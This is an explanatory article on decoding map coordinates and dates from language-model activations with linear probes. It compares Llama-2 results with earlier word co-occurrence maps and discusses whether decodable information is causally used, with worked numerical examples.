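# Maps and Timelines Decoded from Language Models Trained on Text

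## What it means to read a location or a date from a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. It is not given an atlas or a calendar during training, but researchers can take the numbers it computes while processing a city's name, put them through a simple formula, and get a fair estimate of the city's latitude and longitude. The same procedure gives a rough year of death for a historical figure. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for tens of thousands of names with Meta's Llama-2 models, and took the result as evidence that language models learn ingredients of a model of the world. Others are less sure, because simple counts of which words appear near each other had already produced rough maps. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, argues that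 such word associations could account for much of what the formula recovers.

### From a name to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Los Angeles" might become "Los" and "Angeles", and rarer names break into more pieces. Barenholtz found that 97% of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data take more than one token, with a median of three, when split using the vocabulary of Pythia, another family of open models.

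Each token starts as a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, and 8,192 in the largest. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the 7B model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network transforms the result. The layer adds its output to the list, so the contents change but the length stays the same. The list at one layer, for one piece of text, is called an activation.

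Researchers read the activation at the last token of a name mainly because these models process text from left to right. At "Los", the model has no access to what follows, and the name could still turn out to be Los Alamos. Both halves of "Los Angeles" are available only at "Angeles", and attention needs some layers to combine them. A second reason is that the text after a place name could concern almost anything about the place, so training favours activations at that point that suit many continuations. Gurnee and Tegmark saved the last-token activation of every name at every layer, which also let them see at which layers the coordinates are easiest to recover.

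### Linear probes and how to score them

The formula is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, a researcher takes the names of places with known latitudes and chooses the weights that bring the sums closest to those latitudes, without changing the language model.

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096. All the activations below are invented; the latitudes are real, to the nearest degree.

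| City | Activation | True latitude | Predicted latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo (fitting) | 5, −1, 3 | 60 | 61 |
| Cairo (fitting) | 2, −1, 2 | 30 | 29 |
| Nairobi (fitting) | 0, 0, −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Buenos Aires (fitting) | −3, 0, −2 | −35 | −34 |
| Rome (held out) | 4, 0, 2 | 42 | 44 |
| Mumbai (held out) | 1, −1, −1 | 19 | 13 |
| Salvador, Brazil (held out) | 0, 1, 1 | −13 | −3 |

Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the first four cities, those weights are 10, −5 and 2. The predicted latitude for Oslo is then 10 × 5 + (−5) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 61, one degree too far north. The real test is how well the weights predict the held-out cities, which were not used in the fitting. The prediction for Rome is 44, two degrees off, and the errors for the other two are larger.

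Two scores summarise the test. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the mean every time. On the three held-out cities, the probe's squared errors add up to 4 + 36 + 100 = 140, while guessing their mean latitude, 16 degrees, gives 1,526. R² is 1 − 140/1,526, or about 0.91, so the probe accounts for 91% of the variation. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean scores below zero. The median error is the middle value when the errors are ranked by size, which here is six degrees, or roughly 670 km. A probe can have a high R² and still miss by the width of a country, because cities lie so far apart. Similarly, Barenholtz got an R² of 0.78 for year of death from Llama-2-7B with a median error of 95 years, on people whose deaths span nearly 2,800 years.

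Held-out testing matters so much because a real probe has thousands of weights. With three weights and only three cities, least squares would have matched every latitude exactly for almost any activations, even random ones. A probe with 4,096 weights can do the same for 4,096 names, and it still fits a lot of noise when there are somewhat more names. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) measured this effect on 8,000 people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Their plain least-squares probe left about 5% of the variation unexplained on the people used for fitting and about 38% on held-out people.

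The usual remedy is ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark also used. It chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A holds the activations, one row per name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. Emneby and colleagues explain what the penalty does by looking at one principal component at a time, that is, at one of the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked by how much variation it carries. The weight on a component is its covariance with the target divided by (its variance + λ/n), where n is the number of names. Without λ, a component that hardly varies at all can get an enormous weight from a sliver of chance covariance. With λ, the divisor has a floor. Their ridge probe left 27% unexplained in fitting and 28% on held-out people, so it looked worse at first and was much more honest.

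Held-out items also should not repeat what the probe saw during fitting. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and fitted a linear probe to recover it from ELMo, an early language model. The probe scored 71.2% on new sentences, compared with 97.2% for real parts of speech, because most of the words in those sentences had already appeared in the fitting data. A list of distinct place names mostly avoids this problem, but a list of songs can include several by the same artist, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of a creator's works on the same side of the split.

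### Vectors from the company words keep

A much simpler technique also turns words into lists of numbers. It records how often two words appear near each other in a large body of text, which is called co-occurrence, and then compresses that record into a few hundred numbers per word. Words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. The linguist J. R. Firth, quoted by Barenholtz, expressed the idea as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". For example, "Oslo" and "Bergen" both appear near "Norwegian" and "fjord", so their lists are similar, while the list for "Nairobi", which appears near other words, is different.

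The result is a static word vector, which is the same in every sentence. "Sharp" has one vector whether it describes a pain or a suit, and a name of several words gets the average of their vectors. A static entity vector is also fixed, but it belongs to one identified person or place, such as the subject of a Wikipedia article, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France have separate vectors.

A probe can be fitted to static word vectors as easily as to a language model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, lists static vectors among the standard baselines. If a probe can also predict latitude from static vectors, then some of what it finds in a language model was available from word associations alone, before any layer had processed the name.

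### Decodable, arranged as a map, used

A probe that succeeds on held-out names shows that a coordinate is decodable, meaning that someone with labelled examples can recover it from the activations. Saying that the model has a map requires two further claims: that the coordinates are arranged inside the model as a map (or the dates as a timeline), and that the model uses them to produce its answers.

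Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could predict locations well even if the model contained no map. If the activations contained a switch for each country that was on only for places in that country, a latitude probe would give the France switch a weight of about 46 and the Kenya switch a weight near zero. It would then place every French town in the middle of France. Such a model would represent only which country a place is in or, for people, which century they died in. The geography would be in the probe's weights, which were fitted to the researcher's labels. R² would drop only slightly, because Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of about 0.96.

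Evidence for a map has to come from finer detail, such as whether the probe puts Lyon south of Paris, or from countries left out of the fitting entirely, which the probe should still put in roughly the right spot. The model's internal arrangement need not match the coordinates people use, since a rotated or stretched map is still a map and the probe can convert it.

Being able to decode a location or date from a model does not show that the model uses it. As Belinkov explains, the probe is fitted after the model has finished training, and nothing ties the model's later layers to the direction the probe picks out. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested cases where the probed information could not have helped. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense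 was useless for the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such network with about 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did no better on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the static word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to about 63%. In a second experiment, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of meaningless strings. The task depended only on the first letter, but a probe could still tell well above chance which strings contained a "c".

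These were small networks with narrow tasks. A model that has to predict all kinds of text will sometimes predict better by using a city's location, so it would be a little surprising if Llama-2 never did. But this argument shows only that such use is plausible, and it doesn't identify which part of the activation the model uses.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's activations and check whether its output changes as predicted. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied ablation to BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

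| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest-answer guess | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Word prediction starts out so high because BERT could see the words in this version of the test. Both properties were easy to decode, but only deleting part of speech hurt word prediction. The random deletions are a necessary comparison because removing hundreds of directions hurts a model whatever they contain. Elazar and colleagues caution that deleting a property also deletes whatever correlates with it, and that earlier layers may have used phrase boundaries before the deletion.

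The other kind of intervention inserts a value. Emneby and colleagues took someone born in, say, the 1920s and someone born in the 1980s, and replaced the component of the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's. They then had Llama-2-7B complete the sentence "[name] was born in 19". If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s. This is a stricter test than ablation because it predicts which way the answer will move and how far. Swaps along the plain least-squares direction got the model no closer to the second person's decade. Swaps along a ridge probe's direction roughly halved the error, although the researchers had chosen λ for its performance on this same test.

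Held-out testing had already revealed the problem with the least-squares probe on Llama-2, but it doesn't always reveal such problems. In a small model that Emneby and colleagues also studied, trained on sequences from an artificial random process, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, yet steering along its direction did almost nothing. A larger model shows a milder gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into component features. Removing features that mattered mainly to a probe for truth changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 13% to 27% for features that mattered to both the probe and the answers.

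A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision models that count objects and found that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the models' answers, even though probes recovered little of the count from those activations.

A model can use information about location without having an internal map. For example, it could identify Lyon's country using only a feature that marks places as French. An internal map is an arrangement of places inside the model that matches their real arrangement and that the model uses to produce its answers. Good evidence for one would be an intervention that shifts a town's activation northwards and changes the model's answers to fit a place about the right distance further north, even when the shift stays within one country.

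## Maps of cities recovered from word counts

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, the psychologists Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) drew a map of American cities from newspaper articles, fourteen years before Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2. They wanted to know how much geography a person could learn just by reading. Newspapers rarely explain where Memphis is, but if writers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts, the pattern of mentions should still contain some information about location.

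### From paragraphs to similarities

Louwerse and Zwaan meant to use the 50 largest American cities, but they included Louisville, Mesa and Colorado Springs instead of San Juan, Pittsburgh and Toledo. They took random samples of articles published between 1994 and 1996 in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Each sample contained three to five million words in 30,000 to 43,000 paragraphs.

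They used latent semantic analysis, an early way of making static word vectors, because counting joint appearances would not have worked well in samples of that size. Memphis and Nashville, for example, might never share a paragraph. The method starts from a table with a row for every word and a column for every paragraph. The table for the *New York Times* had 53,263 rows and 35,299 columns. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the paragraph, adjusted to give less weight to very frequent and evenly spread words.

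Singular value decomposition then rewrites the table A as a product of three matrices, UΣVᵀ. The middle one, Σ, ranks the patterns in the table by how much of the table each one accounts for. Louwerse and Zwaan kept the 300 strongest patterns, so each word had a vector of 300 numbers. Memphis and Nashville can get similar vectors because both appear near "Tennessee", even if no paragraph mentions both cities.

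To compare two cities, they took the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it for every pair of cities gave a 50-by-50 table for each newspaper. Some entries had little to do with geography. New York and New Orleans had a cosine of 0.88, probably because both names contain "new", and New York also had a cosine of 0.57 with "new house".

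### From distances to positions

Louwerse and Zwaan turned the table into a map by converting the similarities into distances and applying multidimensional scaling, which looks for positions on a flat sheet that reproduce the distances as closely as possible. The method is easier to follow with real distances, such as those below between four of the 50 cities, which are in kilometres and calculated from the cities' coordinates.

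| | Los Angeles | New York | Miami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 1,540 | 3,870 | 4,400 |
| Los Angeles | | 3,950 | 3,770 |
| New York | | | 1,750 |

Seattle can go anywhere on the sheet. Los Angeles has to be 1,540 km away, and it can go straight down because the table gives no direction. New York has to be 3,870 km from Seattle and 3,950 km from Los Angeles. Circles with those radii around the two cities cross at two points, about 3,830 km to the right and left of the line through the cities. Either point would work, so New York can go on the right. Miami also has two candidate points, but the left-hand one is more than 7,000 km from New York, so Miami goes on the right, well below New York. It ends up 1,880 km from New York instead of 1,750 km, because distances on a globe don't quite fit on a flat sheet.

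Scaling programs start from a rough layout of the cities and keep moving all the points to reduce the total mismatch, which statisticians call stress. With 50 cities there are 1,225 distances to match and only 100 coordinates to adjust, so a good fit isn't guaranteed.

Two of the choices in the example were arbitrary. Sending Los Angeles in another direction would have rotated the whole map, and putting New York on the left would have given a mirror image. Neither changes any of the distances. If every position x becomes Qx + b, where Q is a rotation or reflection and b is a shift, then

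‖(Qx + b) − (Qy + b)‖ = ‖x − y‖

Word similarities aren't measured in kilometres, so they don't determine the map's scale. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that their method could not tell the real United States from a version with north and south or east and west swapped, so they needed a real map to orient theirs.

### How good the newspaper map was

They first correlated each axis of the text map with true longitude or latitude. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the R² of the best straight-line fit. They then compared the whole maps using bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to match the other as closely as possible and gives a single correlation. The last column of the table compares each city's population with the number of times a newspaper named the city or, for the students, with their guesses.

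| Source of the estimates | Longitude | Latitude | Whole map | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Short web phrases | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | – |
| 28 students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but the maps are rough. Even the best map, from the *Wall Street Journal*, has an R² of only about 0.28, and the *New York Times* map's is about 0.08. Each newspaper's map was also less accurate for cities in its own part of the country than maps from newspapers on the other coast were.

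The fourth row comes from a check on two possible problems. News stories often open with a city and its state, so the maps might have depended on that habit. Latent semantic analysis also makes it hard to tell which shared words make two cities similar. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the exercise with direct co-occurrence, counting how often two city names appeared within the same four or five words of web text. The correlations were about as high as before, but this took a trillion words, roughly 250,000 times as much text as a newspaper sample, and the two-dimensional layout fitted the co-occurrence counts poorly.

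The University of Memphis students marked the cities on a sheet that was blank except for a grid. They scored much higher on longitude and latitude separately than any map recovered from newspaper text. It is unclear why their score for the whole map is so low when both axis scores are above 0.8, but the axis scores are probably the better guide.

City-name counts from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* predicted population much better than the students did. The students' guesses correlated more strongly with the newspaper counts (0.67 to 0.69) than with the census (0.51). For example, the *New York Times* sample named Washington more than four times as often as Houston, a city with well over twice as many people, and the students put Washington's population at 2.4 million when it was about 600,000. People may judge a city's size partly by how often they hear about it. Washington's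 importance could also have influenced both the newspapers' coverage and the students' guesses.

### China, the Middle East and Middle-earth

The procedure gave similar results for cities in other countries. In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) applied it to 48 Chinese cities, using Chinese books on subjects such as history, philosophy and economics, and to 50 Middle Eastern cities, using Arabic books and news. Across the whole map, estimated and true positions correlated at 0.57 for the Chinese cities and 0.53 for the Middle Eastern ones. When they shuffled the pairing of estimated and true positions 1,000 times, the average correlation was 0.13, which is roughly what bidimensional regression can produce by chance. The number of times a city was mentioned also correlated with its population, at 0.47 in the Chinese texts and 0.61 in the Arabic ones.

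In the published coordinates for the Middle Eastern map, all 19 Iranian cities have positive values on the second axis and all 31 cities outside Iran have negative values. But Latakia, on the Syrian coast, is almost at the same point as Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, about 1,600 km away. The map seems to recover mostly which country or bloc of countries a city belongs to. The Chinese map correctly puts the northeastern cities of Shenyang, Changchun, Anshan and Benxi close together in one corner, but it puts Hong Kong far from Kowloon, which is just across the harbour.

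The title plays on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about someone who handles Chinese symbols without understanding them. Louwerse and colleagues suggested that a reader who knew the position of a single Chinese city could work out the rest from text. One city isn't enough unless the reader can also use the country's outline, because the layout could still be rotated around that city, mirrored or resized. A second city fixes the size and rotation, and a third, out of line with the first two, shows whether the layout is mirrored.

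Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that word co-occurrences in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the longitude and latitude of cities in the fictional Middle-earth. A story about a journey is probably a favourable case, because places close together on the route also tend to appear close together in the book.

### Better estimates, and when co-occurrence is necessary

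The low scores in the 2009 study were partly due to its settings. *Grounding the Ungrounded* (Recchia and Louwerse, 2014) used the same 50 cities and three newspapers but varied document length, the amount of text and the number of dimensions. Leaving out short documents raised the average correlation to 0.66, and 200 dimensions worked better than 300. These settings were selected and scored on the same cities, so 0.66 is somewhat inflated. With other cut-offs for document length, the average fell as low as 0.24.

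For each city in turn, they then fixed the other 49 at their true positions and used text only to place that city. The best average rose only to 0.68, but the method became much less sensitive to the settings, and the average was at least 0.63 at every cut-off for document length.

Their most accurate method was also the simplest. It used 1,283 other American places with known coordinates, and measured how strongly each of the 50 cities was associated with each of them by pointwise mutual information:

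PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

P(x) and P(y) are the frequencies of the two names, and P(x, y) is the frequency with which they appear together. Suppose each name makes up one word in a million and the pair appears once in every hundred million words. The names then appear together 10,000 times as often as expected by chance, and the PMI is about 13. Recchia and Louwerse took the places with the highest PMI for a city, dropped any that were far from the rest, and averaged the coordinates of the others. The correlation with the true map was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the number of neighbours. This method used far more text than the newspaper maps, and it started with the correct coordinates of more than a thousand places. It shows that the places most strongly associated with a city in text are mostly nearby, but not that a map can be drawn without coordinates.

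None of these studies could separate how often writers mention two cities together from what they write about them. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) did so in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* by inventing both the maps and the text. They laid out 20 cities in three ways (at random, in clusters and in a circle) and generated 10,000 short statements for each condition, such as "A is north of B" or "A is far from B". Every pair of cities appeared equally often in one version, while closer pairs appeared more often in the other.

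They tried four standard methods on these texts: latent semantic analysis; a table of PMI scores with negative values set to zero; a form of word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict which words occur together; and GloVe, which fits vectors to co-occurrence counts. When nearby pairs appeared more often, 23 of the 24 combinations of method, map and type of statement produced a significant match with the original map, and many were close to perfect. When all pairs appeared equally often, only two of the 24 did. Both involved the clustered map and statements about compass directions, and even there GloVe failed to separate the two clusters properly.

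The equal-frequency texts still contained plenty of geographic information, since half of them stated which of two cities was north of the other. A fifth method extracted it by storing every statement separately and comparing two cities by their relations to each third city. For example, it treats cities A and B as similar if both are far from C. Its correlations were between 0.83 and 1.00 whether or not nearby pairs appeared more often.

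So the standard methods needed nearby cities to appear together more often, at least in these artificial texts. In ordinary text, they can also find Memphis and Nashville similar because both appear with words like "Tennessee", even if the two cities never appear together. The artificial texts contained no such words. The fifth method's success is relevant to language models because a system that processes whole sentences can in principle learn that one city is north of another from a single statement, so it need not depend on frequency alone.

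### Finding north, and whether people use these cues

Text can also supply the direction that scaling leaves open, if the compass words themselves go into the calculation. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, used ready-made word vectors from fastText, an extension of word2vec that also takes account of pieces of words. They defined a city's linguistic latitude as

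cos(city, North) − cos(city, South)

and its linguistic longitude in the same way from East and West. For 25 European capitals in eight languages, a higher linguistic latitude went with a more northerly position, and the same held for longitude and east. The fit was loose, with an R² of 0.24 for latitude and 0.10 for longitude. Still, this method involved no fitting to real coordinates, so the vectors do contain a weak sense of north.

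Gatti and colleagues also tested whether people's mental maps share the distortions of the text. They showed 43 Italian students pairs of Italian cities and asked which was further north. True latitude predicted the students' accuracy better than linguistic latitude did, but linguistic latitude better predicted their response times. The same pattern appeared when 41 other students named the city at a red dot on a map, although the advantage for response times was slim there and neither predictor accounted for more than about 2% of the variation. The researchers concluded that people build their mental maps partly from language. That could well be true, but Italians also think of the north and south as culturally different, which could shape both what they write and how quickly they answer.

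The Middle-earth study gave more direct evidence, because Louwerse and Benesh controlled where people's knowledge came from. Some participants had read Tolkien's books and others had memorised a map. Overall, the two groups gave very similar estimates of where the cities lay, but the co-occurrence estimates predicted the readers' answers better than the map group's.

In *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics* (2013), Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse replaced map drawing with a task that used only words. They asked 93 students whether pairs of American cities were close together, and timed the answers. Half the students saw one name above the other, and half saw them side by side. Some pairs matched the map, with the northern city on top or the western city on the left, and others were reversed. When the names matched the map, the true difference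 in latitude or longitude predicted response times, but how often the two names appeared together in text did not. When the names were reversed, both predicted response times. Tillman and colleagues suggested that people fall back on word associations when the layout makes it harder to picture the map. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because it comes from separate analyses of the two layouts, and in the side-by-side version the effect of word frequency only just reached significance (p = 0.044).

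### Regression from word vectors

A scaling program uses only the overall similarity between cities. If two cities resemble each other because both have a port, a large bank or a famous football team, that resemblance pulls them together on the map just as a shared border would. A regression is fitted to the true coordinates of some of the cities, so it can give large weights to the parts of the vectors that vary with latitude and small weights to the parts that reflect banking or football. The true coordinates also set the map's orientation and scale.

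In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used logistic regression on word2vec vectors to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities. The facts came from Freebase, a public database, and the vectors had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on 100 billion words of news. The researchers fitted the regression on 60% of the places and tested it on others. Among the numerical facts about countries, latitude and longitude were the easiest to predict. The regression also predicted telephone calling codes well, because they follow world regions, but it did worse than simple guessing on an arbitrary numerical country code.

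They then tested how well the vectors recovered the real distances between held-out cities. Cosines between the raw vectors correlated with those distances at 0.45 in absolute value, while distances between the positions that the regression predicted from the same vectors correlated at 0.88. So the vectors contained much more geographic information than their overall similarities suggested, but extracting it required about a thousand cities with known coordinates.

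For held-out countries the correlation was only 0.49, perhaps partly because there were far fewer countries to learn from. A held-out city's country also helps to place it, since the fitting data usually include other cities from that country, but this help isn't available for a held-out country. Some of the errors on countries fit this explanation. For example, the regression put Nauru, a Pacific island, in the Indian Ocean, where better-known islands such as Mauritius and the Seychelles are.

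In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues used geography to compare kinds of word vectors. They fitted a linear map from each set of vectors to points on a globe, with ridge regression's penalty on large weights. They used 124 cities for fitting and 316 for testing. Random vectors missed by about 10,000 km on average, or a quarter of the way around the Earth. Latent semantic analysis, the oldest method, was the most accurate, with an average error of 1,437 km and a median of 1,159 km. The average error was 1,686 km for fastText and 2,044 km for the best version of GloVe. Konkol and colleagues point out that latent semantic analysis uses whole documents as context, while most of the newer methods use only a few neighbouring words.

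They also found that many of the largest errors came from cities that share a name with someone more famous. Kobe's vector mixed the Japanese city with the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck's mixed the capital of North Dakota with the German chancellor. Static entity vectors avoid this problem, and Barenholtz later used them to rerun the Llama-2 comparison.

A language model can in principle use the rest of a sentence to tell which Kobe is meant, so its activations might do better. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard tested this on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. They inserted each name into simple sentences such as "He lives in X" and ran them through BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word. They then fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the cities'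 coordinates, and did the same with word2vec. The table gives the average errors, in kilometres, on held-out cities.

| Source of the vectors | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

When the coordinates were randomly shuffled, the errors were about 6,900 km for the linear probe and 8,000 km for the network. Every model had smaller errors than these, so each contained some geographic information. But only BERT large beat word2vec, and only with the linear probe. The predicted positions were accurate enough to suggest the right continent but little more.

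These numbers probably understate how much geographic information the models contained. Liétard and colleagues averaged the last four layers, so they would have missed any coordinates that were easier to recover from earlier layers. They also chose the penalty on the linear probe's weights partly to save time, without tuning it for accuracy. Konkol and colleagues got smaller errors with similar static vectors, though on different cities, which suggests that a better probe would have helped. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa consistently beat the base versions with both kinds of probe. Even the large versions represented each token with only 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as the smallest Llama-2.

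## Probing Llama-2 for places and dates

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models contained only limited geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark replied in October 2023 that the models had probably been too small. The largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest Llama-2 model has 70 billion. Gurnee and Tegmark also used far more data than anyone before them, about 187,000 names and headlines. Most of the later debate is about their results.

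### Six lists of names

Three of the lists contain places, and the other three contain people, artworks and events with a date.

| List | Entries | Examples | Probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Los Angeles, St. Peter's Basilica, Caspian Sea | Latitude and longitude |
| United States | 29,997 | Fenway Park, Columbia University, Riverside County | Latitude and longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge, Trump International Hotel | Latitude and longitude |
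| Historical figures | 37,539 | Cleopatra, Dante Alighieri, Carl Sagan | Year of death |
| Artworks | 31,321 | Stephen King's It, Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody | Release date |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj | Publication date |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose English article had at least 5,000 views over three years. The American list adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York list comes from the city government's records of schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from any decade. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines appeared in the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

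Some entries contain strong hints about the location or date. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, where they took the activation, would not be the name of a state. But the model still processes "Iowa" first, and attention can carry that information forward to "County". "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" includes the name of the band, which narrows down the date even for someone who has never heard the song. A headline about socially distanced pilgrims very likely dates from the Covid-19 pandemic.

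### Scores by layer, size and prompt

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate ridge probe for every list, model and layer. The weights that minimise the ridge formula have an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

For the world list and the 70B model, A has roughly 32,000 rows (one per place used in the fitting) and 8,192 columns, and Y has two columns, latitude and longitude. The probe therefore has about 16,000 weights. λ was chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each fitting example using a probe fitted on all the others. The table gives R² on held-out items, using activations from 60% of the way through the layers.

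| List | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Barenholtz later reproduced the world result for the 7B model, with an R² of 0.87. The median error was about 760 km on the places he could also match to a static entity vector.

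The New York list had by far the lowest scores, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its places are obscure. R² also measures error relative to how spread out the places are, so an error of five kilometres is negligible on the world list but lowers the score substantially within a city. Relative to the scores, though, the 70B model's lead over the smaller models was widest on this list. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

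R² generally rose steadily through the first half of the layers and levelled off after that. Gurnee and Tegmark started from layer 1, so Barenholtz added a probe on the starting list of numbers for a name's last token, before any attention. For Llama-2-7B, this gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude, 0.56 for longitude and 0.31 for year of death, so the layers account for much, but not all, of the final score. Larger models also scored higher. The Llama-2 models scored well above the Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that this gap came from the amount of training text, since Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

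The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as a number that is either very high or very low for places in the far north. Across all three models and six lists, it never improved R² by more than 0.02 over the weighted sum, and for headlines in the 7B model its R² was 0.10 lower. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly. The comparison does show that a weighted sum recovers about as much as a modest network can, although the network's lower scores on some lists suggest that it overfitted.

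They also tried putting different text before the names. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude, or mentioning that it was in New York, made almost no difference. This fits the idea that the model computes a place's rough location whenever it processes the name, whatever the surrounding text asks. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores surprisingly far. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them, probably because capitals split a name into unfamiliar tokens, but the drop was smaller. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to each headline and taking the activation there, perhaps because the model gathers a summary of the sentence at that point.

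### How a probe can draw a map the model lacks

A small example shows how to test for the country switches that worried Gurnee and Tegmark. Suppose a model's activations contain only six switches, for Spain, Germany, France, Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania. A researcher fits a latitude probe with a baseline and a weight for each switch, but leaves France out of the fitting. The baseline is then 17 degrees, the average of the other five countries. The weights are +23 for Spain, +34 for Germany, −16 for Uganda, −17 for Kenya and −23 for Tanzania. The probe puts every place in those five countries at its country's average latitude, and the resulting map looks quite good.

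The switch for France was never on during the fitting, so its weight is zero, and the probe puts every French town at the baseline latitude of 17 degrees, level with the southern Sahara. Leaving whole countries out of the fitting is therefore a good test for this kind of model.

The test works less well if the model also has switches for larger regions, such as Europe and East Africa. If the probe is fitted again with these two switches and a very small penalty on the weights, the Europe switch gets a positive weight from Spain and Germany, and that weight also applies to France.

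| Country | True average latitude | Country switches only | Country and region switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Germany | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Uganda | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanzania | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| France (left out) | 46 | 17 | 37 |

France is now on the correct side of the baseline but nine degrees too far south. The model in this example still has only two levels of group membership, with no latitudes or arrangement of places.

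### Leaving out countries and centuries

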